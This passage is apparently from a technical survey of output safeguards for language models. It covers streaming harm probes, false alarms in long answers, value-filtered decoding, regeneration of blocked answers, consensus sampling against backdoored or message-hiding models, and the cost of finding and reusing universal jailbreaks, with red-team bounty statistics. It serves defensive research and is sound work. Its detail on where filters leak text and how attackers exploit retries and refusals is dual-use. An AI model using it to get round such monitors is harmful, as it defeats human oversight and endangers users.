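One approach, used in the algorithm of Li and colleagues, is to go back and revise earlier choices. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much of the probability after each beginning is still valid. If most continuations of the current text turn out to be forbidden, it lowers the probability of the earlier choice and decides at random whether to keep it. In the example with two openings, it writes A, finds that only 1% of what follows is allowed, and lowers the target probability of A from 90% to 8%. It keeps A with probability 0.08/0.9, or about 9%, and otherwise switches to B. The overall probability of A is then 8%, the same as with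 whole-answer rejection. Li and colleagues prove that the relative odds are right for the sequences explored so far. The algorithm treats every continuation of a beginning as valid until it has checked what follows.

Compared with token removal, this took about 20% more calls to the language model in one setting and 60% more in another. Accuracy improved greatly in some cases: one code model's share of correct function names rose from 10.98% to 50.60%. Backing up by no more than eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

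Lipkin and colleagues focus instead on speed. A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and checking a slow rule against each of them at every step takes too long. Their method draws one token and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it from the pool and draws again. With plain rejection, the average number of draws at a step would be one divided by the local pass rate, which is the total probability of the permitted tokens. When failed tokens are removed, there can be no more rejections than there are forbidden tokens. In one set of tests, the method usually checked two or three tokens per step and was about 50 times as fast as checking the whole vocabulary.

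On its own, this speeds up token removal but does not remove the distortion. To correct the distortion, the program writes several answers in parallel and weights each one by an estimate of the local pass rate at every step. It drops answers with low weights and copies those with high weights. Answers that begin with A get a weight of about 0.01 and those that begin with B get a weight of 1, which restores the 8% share on average. On a task of inferring a planner's goal, accuracy rose from 18% with plain token removal to 53%, while the time per example rose from 0.8 to 2.6 seconds. On database queries, accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, while the running time increased to about five times as long.

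The method of Parys and colleagues restarts after each failure, but it stores each forbidden beginning it finds in a tree and subtracts the probability of that beginning from later draws, so it never draws the same one twice. The accepted texts follow exactly the whole-answer distribution, and the acceptance rate never falls. To get 100 valid molecules written in a chemical notation, the method needed an average of 183 draws, compared with 793 for plain rejection sampling. The earlier proof that no stopping rule can beat 1/S doesn't apply here, because it assumes a fixed distribution of draws and this method changes the distribution after each one.

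A deterministic streaming filter would fit this method in one respect. Once the filter has flagged a beginning, no continuation can pass, so the program could safely store that beginning. But a model can phrase the same harmful sentence in an enormous number of ways, and each stored beginning rules out only one of them. Parys and colleagues report that their method struggles in this situation, when the forbidden texts are many, individually unlikely, and share few beginnings. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so it is a tool for providers rather than chat users.

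### The streaming filter in Constitutional Classifiers++

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues built uses the first option and stops the answer. A probe runs on every exchange while the model writes. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations from all layers, producing a logit that rises with the estimated chance of harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

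Single tokens can get high scores by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens when they train the probe. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, so the spike has little effect. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it has to store only one number between tokens.

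Smoothing also delays detection. Suppose the logit jumps from −4 to +4 at the first harmful token and stays there. The 16-token average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token, so a filter with its threshold at zero would let the first eight through.

Training raises another problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges that share the same harmless first half, after which one turns harmful. An ordinary loss function, which averages the prediction error over all tokens, would push the probe toward a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared half, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at token t by

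wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the smoothed logit and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. This is the softmax function again, and it puts nearly all the weight on the tokens that the probe considers most harmful. With smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless beginning as harmless at almost no cost, even in an exchange that ends badly. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, which is appropriate because in use one flag would block the rest of the answer. Attack success on a stored set of jailbreaks was highest for a probe trained without either the smoothing or the weighting, and lowest for one trained with both.

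The second of the system's two stages is a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that the probe passes on to it, the final score combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so the second classifier can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. During the month of silent testing, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 exchanges for each one the system flagged. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 traffic would add about 1% to the computation. The system also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of any system that Cunningham and colleagues gave to human red-teamers.

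### False alarms in long answers

A flag at any point ends the answer, so a long harmless answer has more chances to set one off. If each check has a false-alarm rate f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false-alarm rate per check, f, is 1 in 10,000, an answer with 1,000 checks has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm. To keep that chance at 0.1%, f would have to be about one in a million. Neighboring checks read nearly the same text, so real false alarms still build up, but more slowly than these figures imply.

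In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an existing detector called Kelp on a set of answers from the model Qwen3-8B. Kelp wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe answers when it judged each answer as a whole, and 7.5% when a high score at any token counted as a flag. On another test collection, most of the false alarms from both Kelp and the paper's own detector came from the longest fifth of the safe answers.

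Their detector estimates at each token i a probability qᵢ that the answer turns harmful there, and combines the estimates into a running risk:

risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

This risk has the same form as the false-alarm formula, and it can never fall as the answer gets longer. Garg and colleagues train the detector so that the risk at the end of the answer matches the label of the whole answer, which teaches the detector to keep each qᵢ small in long safe texts. On the first set of answers, its streaming false-alarm rate was 4.5%, compared with 7.5% for Kelp.

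Another remedy is to require more evidence before stopping an answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming classifier, requires two unsafe tokens in a row. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, a single-token rule would stop 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers, and the two-token rule about 0.1%. The filter in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops an answer when the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset total. With the same error rate and a total of five, it would stop 0.4% of harmless 1,000-token answers but 56% of harmless 5,000-token ones, so the total needs to be adjusted for answer length.

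Checking less often helps too. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks after each sentence. It counts a false alarm if the filter flags a safe answer at any check, which is the right definition for a streaming filter. The average false-alarm rate over five benchmarks is 7.41%. That is far too high for general traffic, though some of the benchmarks contain safe answers chosen because they look dangerous.

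Some false alarms don't depend on the answer's length. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a filter that also sees the prompt on 332 pairs of answers. Each pair answered one prompt, and only one of the two answers turned harmful partway through. The base version flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. In a later version, 37.4% of the false alarms on standard benchmarks came within the first three tokens of the answer, when there was little to judge, so the filter must have been reacting to the prompt. Such a filter behaves partly like an input filter, so resending a blocked prompt helps less than the formulas for independent attempts predict.

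### Text that the user has already seen

A streaming filter needs some harmful text before it can recognize harm, and by then the user may have read it. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares three streaming detectors on 813 unsafe answers. With false alarms limited to 5%, the median delay was 5 tokens for the best detector and 7 for the other two. With a limit of 1%, the delays rose to 8.3, 12 and 17 tokens. Lowering the false-alarm rate thus makes a filter miss more harmful answers and react later to those it catches. Seventeen tokens are about a dozen words, which is too short for a procedure but long enough to name an ingredient.

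Leaked text also reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. In the example with 20 segments and a = 0.8, a complete answer takes 87 attempts on average. If the first ten segments are enough for the attacker's purpose and stay on the screen after a block, the average falls to 1/0.8¹⁰, or about nine. An evaluator who counts every blocked attempt as a failure would miss this reduction. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on stored jailbreaks, they counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the attacks' success rate.

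Yu and colleagues hold text back in a buffer and show the user each sentence only after the filter has approved it. The model writes the next sentence in the meantime, so the main drawback is a short wait at the start. The buffer also makes backing up possible, because a system can't quietly redraw a sentence that the user has already read. But a buffer doesn't help with harm that becomes clear only over several sentences. Their filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, but when it caught one at the second sentence, it had already released the first.

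The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reads a partial answer and predicts how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can stop the answer before anything harmful appears. A good prediction can also help the model choose its next token.

### Value-filtered decoding

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of a partial answer as the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model completes it without the filter. The method draws a candidate for the next token and accepts it if the partial answer with that token added has a value of at least a threshold c. Otherwise it tries another candidate, and if a whole batch fails, it takes the one with the highest value. This is rejection sampling of single tokens, so it changes the mix of answers in the way described above. The user always gets an answer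 and never sees a block.

If the values were exact and a permitted token were always available, the method would never finish a harmful answer. A complete answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a harmful one always falls below the threshold. Every failure therefore comes from errors in the estimated values or from the fallback used when no candidate passes.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on needless interventions, meaning cases in which the value dips below c although the model's own answer would have ended safely. For a prompt that the model answers safely with probability p, the chance of such a dip is at most

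c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, which start at (1 − p)/p. Among answers that end safely, the expected odds after the next token always equal the current odds. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property reaches a given level with probability at most its starting value divided by that level. Setting the level to (1 − c)/c, the odds when V = c, gives the bound.

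With p = 0.98 and c = 0.5, the bound is about 2% regardless of the answer's length. Exact values would thus solve the problem of false alarms that accumulate with length. The bound is useful only for prompts that the model usually answers safely. At p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, it is 100% and therefore uninformative.

The proof may not hold for estimated values, because errors can make the odds drift upward. Einbinder and colleagues therefore used a collection of known safe answers to set c so that the method would interfere with no more than a desired share of them. This restores the guarantee for new prompts of the same kind, but an attacker's prompts are of a different kind. The guarantee also covers only interference with safe answers, so it doesn't limit how many harmful ones get through.

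They also calculate how much damage errors can do at a single step. Suppose every estimate is within η of the true value. Only tokens whose true value lies within η of the threshold can end up on the wrong side. Let G be the total probability of the tokens that should pass, u the part of G that lies within η above the threshold, and d the probability of the forbidden tokens within η below it. The probability of any set of tokens can then be off by at most

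the larger of u/G and d/(G − u + d)

With G = 0.8, u = 0.04 and d = 0.06, that limit is 7.3 percentage points. A common alternative keeps all tokens and multiplies each one's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength. Its error can be as large as tanh(λη/2), or 46 percentage points for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. The threshold does better when few tokens have values close to it and worse when many do. Both limits apply to a single token, and the errors can add up over an answer of several hundred tokens.

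In experiments with three small open-weight models, the interference rate stayed close to the chosen target. In a separate test on three public datasets, the share of harmless answers rose from between 76% and 86% to about 93%. The same language model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final answers, so its mistakes could have raised the measured result. Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimated values. On one dataset, noise as large as the estimates' variation lowered the harmless share from 93.5% to 85%, and on another it made almost no difference. Random noise is a milder test than an attacker, who would look for prompts on which the estimator overrates harmful text. The experiment does not show how large those errors can be.

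## What changes when the provider regenerates blocked answers

When a filter blocks an answer, the provider can either refuse the request or generate another answer to the same prompt, showing the user only one that passes. If it regenerates, it does the retrying that an attacker would otherwise have to do, and one request can contain several attempts. If the filter blocks most answers to a prompt, regeneration can make a single request several times as likely to return a harmful answer.

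### The amplification factor

Suppose the system makes at most R attempts per request and refuses if the filter blocks them all. As before, one attempt delivers answer y with probability q(y)a(y). The system reaches attempt r only if the filter blocked the r − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − Z)^(r−1). The chance that a request delivers y is therefore

q(y)a(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + … + (1 − Z)^(R−1)] = q(y)a(y) × (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z

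The amplification factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which is also the average number of attempts the system makes per request. It can't exceed R, because it is a sum of R terms that are each at most 1, and it approaches 1/Z as R grows. For a hard filter, 1/Z is the envelope constant M, so unlimited regeneration multiplies the chance of a harmful answer per request by M.

In the earlier example of a prompt that raises the harmful rate to 0.9, Z is 0.109 and S is 0.009:

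| Attempts allowed per request | Amplification factor | Chance of a harmful answer per request | Requests per harmful answer | Requests refused after blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9% | 111 | 89% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.4% | 41 | 71% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.7% | 18 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 9.2 | 8.3% | 12 | 0% |

A harmful answer still takes 111 attempts on average, but with unlimited regeneration the attacker sends only 12 requests and the provider makes the other 99 attempts. For the original prompt in that example, Z is 0.979 and the factor never exceeds 1.02. Regeneration therefore matters most for prompts that get past the model's refusals.

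An evaluator can easily miss the effect, because the share of delivered answers that are harmful is S/Z, or 8.3%, in every row of the table. The rows differ only when the evaluator divides the number of harmful answers delivered by the number of requests.

In an early example, a voting system that Watts and Sokol tested in 2024, regenerating blocked answers raised the rate of unsafe answers by a factor of only about 1.14. They told a GPT-3.5 customer service bot to keep a password secret and used a prompt that made it reveal the password in 11 of 50 answers. Six checkers voted on each answer, and at least four had to disapprove to block it. The system needed 1,137 attempts to produce 1,000 accepted answers, of which 32 (3.2%) were unsafe. If it had refused after each block instead, 32 of 1,137 requests (2.8%) would have received unsafe answers.

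The checkers wrongly rejected only one answer, so they caught 136 unsafe answers and missed 32, a miss rate of 19%. Watts and Sokol forecast that more checkers could bring the unsafe share down to one in a trillion, at 41 or 160 times the cost of unchecked answers, depending on the formula. Both forecasts rely on the 11 unsafe answers in the first sample. If every checker approves some rare kind of unsafe answer, adding more checkers won't remove it.

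### CP-k and copyright

The same factor appears in proved guarantees. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. In the simplest version, they split the data so that each work is in only one half, and they train a separate model on each half. For any given work, one of these two "safe" models has never seen it. Their CP-k algorithm then filters a model p, which may have been trained on all the data:

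1. Draw an answer y from p.
2. For each safe model, divide the probability that p gives y by the probability that the safe model gives it.
3. Deliver y if every ratio is at most 2^k. Otherwise go back to step 1.

A memorized work usually fails because p gives it a much higher probability than the model that never saw it. Let ν be the share of draws that pass. The algorithm delivers a passing answer with probability p(y)/ν, and step 3 guarantees that p(y) is at most 2^k times the safe model's probability. So

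probability of delivering y ≤ (2^k / ν) × probability of y under the safe model

and each delivered answer takes 1/ν draws on average. If the algorithm refused after one failed draw, the bound would be 2^k without the division by ν.

A stricter threshold can therefore weaken the guarantee. Suppose half of all draws pass at k = 3, but only 5% pass at k = 1. The multiplier is 8/0.5 = 16 at k = 3 and 2/0.05 = 40 at k = 1.

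Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on a model of small images whose training data was about 2% copies of two planted images. At k = 500, 96.5% of draws passed, so regeneration multiplied the probability of each passing image by only 1.04. None of 2,000 delivered images copied the planted ones. The researchers estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of about 2^−7680, so even with a multiplier of 2^500, the bound on an exact copy is below 2^−7000.

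The algorithm needs the probability of a complete answer under every model. The models must also give reasonable probability to some of the same answers, or no answer will pass. Finally, the algorithm needs a safe model for each thing it protects against. Splitting the data in half provides a safe model for a single copyrighted text, but dangerous technical knowledge is often spread over many documents, so both halves would probably contain it.

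### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) deals with harm that nobody can detect by reading an answer, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text. Its algorithm compares n models and relies on at least s of them being safe, but nobody needs to know which.

1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives y.
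3. Deliver y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all n.
4. If y fails, go back to step 1. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means delivering nothing.

With three models and s = 2, an answer that the models give probabilities of 0.008, 0.009 and 0.010 passes 94% of the time. An answer passes 0.1% of the time if one model gives it a probability of 0.3 and the other two give it 0.0001.

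A round draws y with the average of all n probabilities, which cancels the denominator in step 3. The round therefore delivers y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values. That can't exceed the average over the s models that are actually safe. Repeating the round multiplies it by the amplification factor, which is at most R. Summing over all harmful answers gives

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

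If each safe model gives one harmful answer in a million, a cap of 10 rounds limits the risk to 1 in 100,000. This limit holds even if the other models are malicious, and nobody has to define harm in advance.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. This happens with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the chance that one round delivers an answer. The overlap of two safe models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. At Z = 0.1, the algorithm abstains 35% of the time with 10 rounds and needs 44 rounds to get below 1%. Even with 44 rounds, the risk grows at most 10-fold, because the amplification factor can't exceed 1/Z.

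Kalai and colleagues also prove that no method that always answers can have a worst-case multiplier below 1/Z. Any other distribution must give some answer a higher probability than unlimited consensus sampling does. If the safe models are the s models that assign that answer the lowest probabilities, its multiplier is above 1/Z.

One experiment tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would deliver such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the malicious source assigned all its probability to its own images. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

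Long texts are harder because even two safe models may have almost no overlap on them. Missing probabilities for unlikely tokens can add to the problem. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applied a related rule to single tokens. With K2.6, the provider's sampling settings had already removed unlikely tokens, and the rule abstained where two reference models had no possible next token in common.

Kalai and colleagues expect the algorithm to work better against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. If every model gives a harmful answer to a prompt, the consensus answer is harmful too. The bound applies to each request separately, so the risk adds up when someone sends many requests.

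### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes "reliable consensus sampling" to eliminate abstention. The algorithm runs the same R rounds but stores every rejected answer with its acceptance probability. If all rounds fail, it selects up to s stored answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one whose n − s highest model probabilities have the largest sum.

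The bound on the risk gains a second term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But it is large whenever the models overlap little, which is when ordinary consensus sampling abstains. In the paper's simulations, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 75.75% of the time on average, so the fallback would choose about three quarters of the answers. The lower bound of 1/Z also applies to this algorithm, since it always answers.

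The headline result is that the "safe rate" rose from 12.56% with ordinary consensus sampling to 77.42% with the new version. An answer counts as safe if it came from a model labeled safe, whatever it contains, and an abstention doesn't count as safe. If both rates are shares of all runs, the share of delivered answers that came from safe models rose from about 52% to 77%, but an attacker's chance of getting an answer from an unsafe model roughly doubled, from about 12% per request to about 23%.

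### Training the model to pass more often

Regeneration takes many attempts when Z is small, so a provider might train the model to produce more answers that pass. The GUARD method of Kim and colleagues does this for the hard text constraints described earlier. It first prompts the model to meet the constraint, then trains it toward the distribution that filtering the original model would give. A final yes/no check rejects any remaining failures.

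Let g be that ideal filtered distribution, a′ the trained model and g′ the trained model after the final check. Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + log(1/acceptance rate)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side is what training reduces. Neither term on the right can be negative, so a small left side guarantees both little distortion and few rejections. The acceptance rate rose to 0.416 for texts containing "amazing" and to 0.306 for stories with a happy ending, which cut the average number of draws from 435 to 2.4 and from 200 to 3.3.

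Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against jailbreaks but didn't test it. In their tasks, every text that passes the check is correct by definition, but a safety filter misses some harmful answers, and GUARD would train the model to match a distribution that includes them. With the prompt in the first table, 8.3% of that distribution is harmful. A model that matched it perfectly would pass the filter every time, so the provider would never need to regenerate, but it would still give a harmful answer to 8.3% of requests. GUARD would save the provider computing power, but protecting users requires training that lowers the harmful rate h.

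### Refusing or regenerating

The main benefit of regeneration is that it rescues ordinary users from false alarms. Suppose 1% of prompts are attacks like the one in the first table, and the other 99% never lead to harmful answers but have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If attempts are independent, a million requests give these results:

| Attempt | Ordinary requests answered on this attempt | Harmful answers delivered on this attempt |
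|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989,010 | 90 |
| 2 | 989 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 71 |

After one block, there is a 90% chance that the prompt is an attack, and after two it is nearly certain. A second attempt lets through about 12 harmless answers for each harmful one, while a third lets through about 72 harmful answers for each harmless one. A second attempt is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful answer is less than about 12 times as bad as refusing an ordinary user. Mild rudeness might meet that condition, but help with a weapon does not. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, that limit of 12 rises to about 1,250. The limit falls if false alarms tend to repeat on the same prompt, because a second attempt then lets through fewer harmless answers.

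Experiments in other fields show the same pattern. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models generate programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program with a fuller set. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard ones a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people check mathematics answers that an automatic checker had accepted. They found that 28% of the accepted answers were wrong on problems that needed two attempts, and 49% on problems that needed five to eight.

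A system can also tell the model what was wrong before it tries again. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared this with blind retries on 426 answers that had failed their company's scoring system. Up to three blind retries produced a passing answer in 49.1% of cases. Rewriting by a separate safety-tuned model raised this to 96.9%, but the average usefulness score fell by 22.3%. The same scoring system guided the rewriting and decided what passed, so the higher rate doesn't show that the answers improved in ways the system can't measure. The amplification formula doesn't cover feedback either, because each new attempt comes from a different distribution.

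A safer option may be to send a blocked request to a different model, as Anthropic's apps do for some requests. If the second model has a per-attempt success of S₂, the total chance of a harmful answer is

S + (1 − Z) × S₂

In the first table's example, a second attempt with the same model raises the chance of a harmful answer from 0.9% to 1.7%. A fallback model with S₂ = 0.001 raises it only to 0.99%. Whichever model answers, the provider should record every blocked attempt as a flag on the account. Otherwise, an attacker could cause about 99 blocks per harmful answer with none of them recorded there.

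## Attackers who learn from refusals and reuse a success

In rejection sampling, the proposal and the acceptance rule are known in advance, so a rejected draw adds no information. An attacker knows neither, so each refusal or block gives a little evidence about the prompt that produced it. The earlier proof that no stopping rule beats 1/S holds for one fixed prompt, but it sets no lower limit on the expected number of attempts for an attacker who can change the prompt.

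### What a run of refusals reveals

Suppose an attacker can't tell whether a prompt's S is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. A run of 1,500 failures has a probability of 5% in the first case and 74% in the second, so it is about 15 times as likely if S is the lower value. The attacker can therefore learn from failures alone that the prompt is probably a poor one.

Awan and Rao (2021), in *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling*, study the same kind of evidence as a privacy leak. They consider a database that protects the people in it by adding randomness to its answers, and that uses rejection sampling to do so. The acceptance rate depends on the private data, and anyone who times the reply can work out roughly how many draws it took. If the two possible acceptance rates are p and q, a reply on draw k shifts the log odds between them by

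log(p/q) + (k − 1) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The second term grows with k, so unless p and q are equal, a long enough run can provide arbitrarily strong evidence.

A provider that regenerates blocked answers out of sight has the same problem, because the user can infer a block from the delay. With up to ten attempts per request, the attack prompt in the earlier example needed 6.3 attempts on average, while an ordinary prompt needs about one. Awan and Rao propose, among other remedies, fixing the number of draws in advance so that every reply takes equally long, though this leaves a small chance that no draw passes. They also show that running the draws in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the information leaked.

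### Adaptive rejection sampling

Statisticians also use rejections to make later draws cheaper. In adaptive rejection sampling, the program computes the target's height at each rejected point and uses it to pull the envelope down toward the target. Accepted draws still follow the target exactly, but the acceptance rate rises. If pₙ is the acceptance rate on draw n, the chance that the first acceptance comes on draw k is

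pₖ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ₋₁)

When an attacker learns from refusals, the acceptance rate changes between attempts, so the number of attempts no longer follows a geometric distribution. At a constant acceptance rate of 0.1, an attacker needs 10 attempts on average. If the rate starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 after every rejection, the average falls to 3.7.

An attacker has less information, because they see a verdict instead of the height of a curve, and nothing guarantees that a changed prompt will do better than the last one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many attempts learning will save. But an attacker can always resend the same prompt, so 1/S is an upper bound on the expected number of attempts the most efficient attack needs. A safeguard designer would be wrong to quote it as the minimum.

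The measured strength of an attack that learns also depends heavily on how long it can search. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that revises its prompt after each attempt with a fixed template. The revising method led by 32 percentage points when it could run five searches and draw up to 25 answers per request, while the template got one answer. The revising method trailed by 50 points when it was limited to a single search and each method got at most five answers. Both the number of searches and the number of answers changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

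### The cost of finding and reusing a jailbreak

The largest saving comes from reuse. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that someone can use again and again, for harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model. Let K be the average number of attempts needed to find one, S₂ the per-attempt success afterwards, and Q the number of harmful answers the attacker wants. The two strategies then cost

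blind resampling: Q/S
search and reuse: K + Q/S₂

With K = 200,000, S = 1/5,000 and S₂ = 0.5:

| Harmful answers wanted | Attempts, blind resampling | Attempts, search and reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 200,002 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 200,020 |
| 40 | 200,000 | 200,080 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 200,200 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 202,000 |

Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point:

Q = K / (1/S − 1/S₂) ≈ 40

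Blind resampling takes fewer attempts than reuse for an attacker who wants up to 40 answers, and reuse takes fewer beyond that. An attacker with hundreds of questions therefore has a reason to look for a universal jailbreak that someone with a single question lacks.

Lowering S without raising K protects only against blind resampling. If a better filter cut S to 1 in 50,000 and left K alone, blind resampling would take ten times as many attempts, but getting a hundred answers with reuse would still take about 200,200. Reuse would break even at 4 answers instead of 40.

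People can also share a jailbreak. If 1,000 people want one answer each, blind resampling takes 5,000 attempts per person, but the average falls to 202 if one person searches for a jailbreak and shares it with the rest.

A provider can counter this by finding and blocking the jailbreak. If the jailbreak yields only L answers before it is blocked, each answer takes an average of K/L + 1/S₂ attempts, and with L below 40 the search takes more attempts than it saves. But the patch has to cover more than the exact wording. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected widely circulated prompts to work poorly because providers patch them, but the ideas behind those prompts to remain useful.

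### Whether a successful prompt works again

One success is weak evidence of a high S₂. Suppose prompts vary in their chance of success in the way requests did in the earlier Beta example, with α = 0.4, β = 4 and an average of 9%. A prompt that has worked once has an expected chance of

(α + 1)/(α + β + 1) = 26%

of working the next time. After ten successes in ten attempts, the figure is 72%. An attacker who wants a reliable prompt therefore has to spend attempts on checking it, and K should include them.

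There is little direct evidence. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, mention a jailbreak prompt that worked on 5 of 10 attempts, made with a method whose published success rate was 80%. The two numbers are compatible because a published rate is usually an ASR@N and doesn't measure S₂.

Their main experiments are less informative than they look. They ran four attack methods on five open-weight models and found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a judge had to return ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the judge's inconsistency had caused all of it, and it doesn't show that the prompts had stopped working. The models also had no output filter.

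Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, set a more useful standard by calling a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. This suggests an S₂ of around 0.75, averaged over requests. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 70% has about a one in five chance of reaching 75% on 72 requests, so some that qualify were lucky. But the team's automatic graders missed 24% of the real successes in a hand-labeled sample, which makes jailbreaks look less reliable than they are. Success rates also differ between requests, and a universal jailbreak may never work on some of them.

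The break-even point hardly depends on S₂, so an evaluator's error in S₂ matters far less than an error in K. At S₂ = 0.05, a tenth of the value in the example, the break-even point is still about 40 answers, and at 0.005 it is only 42.

S₂ could be lower for correct answers because disguise reduces accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, and advise against relying on this loss for safety.

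### Red-team discovery rates

The best public evidence about K comes from the bounty programs of Cunningham and colleagues, which offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight in enough detail to count as harmful on the checklist described earlier.

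| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 114,000 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 198,000 |

The last row represents an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions to that standard.

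The rate of 1 in 198,000 measures how often a search by skilled attackers produces a reusable result, so its inverse is an estimate of K, close to the 200,000 used in the example. The rate shouldn't be used as S in the formulas. An attack counts as a vulnerability only if it answers at least six questions, so a single attempt can't be one. A prompt that answered one question once in every 100 attempts would have an S of 0.01 for that question but would add nothing to the count of vulnerabilities. The queries also weren't repeated draws from one distribution, because the attackers were trying to win a large prize and tested ideas, dropped the bad ones and built on the good ones.

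The person who found the one vulnerability in the production system reported 30 hours of work. Participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, so at that pace the successful search took about 3,400 queries. The other 1,700 hours of work produced no vulnerabilities. That larger figure is the better estimate of the average effort needed to find one, but a lucky searcher may need only a small fraction of it.

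One event also leaves the rate very uncertain. If the expected number of finds in 198,000 queries is λ, the chance of seeing at most one is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

The probability of at most one success, (1 + λ)e^(−λ), equals 5% at λ = 4.74. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of about 1 in 42,000 per query, and the matching lower bound is about 1 in 3.9 million. Both bounds treat the queries as independent, which is questionable because people were learning as they went.

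For the same reason, the fall from 0.0187 to 0.005 is weaker evidence than it appears. If the production system had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would have turned up one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the newer designs as a group is stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the oldest system would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But the systems weren't all tested under the same conditions. Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series. They also gave later participants sample questions with the grading checklists, which probably made vulnerabilities easier to find.

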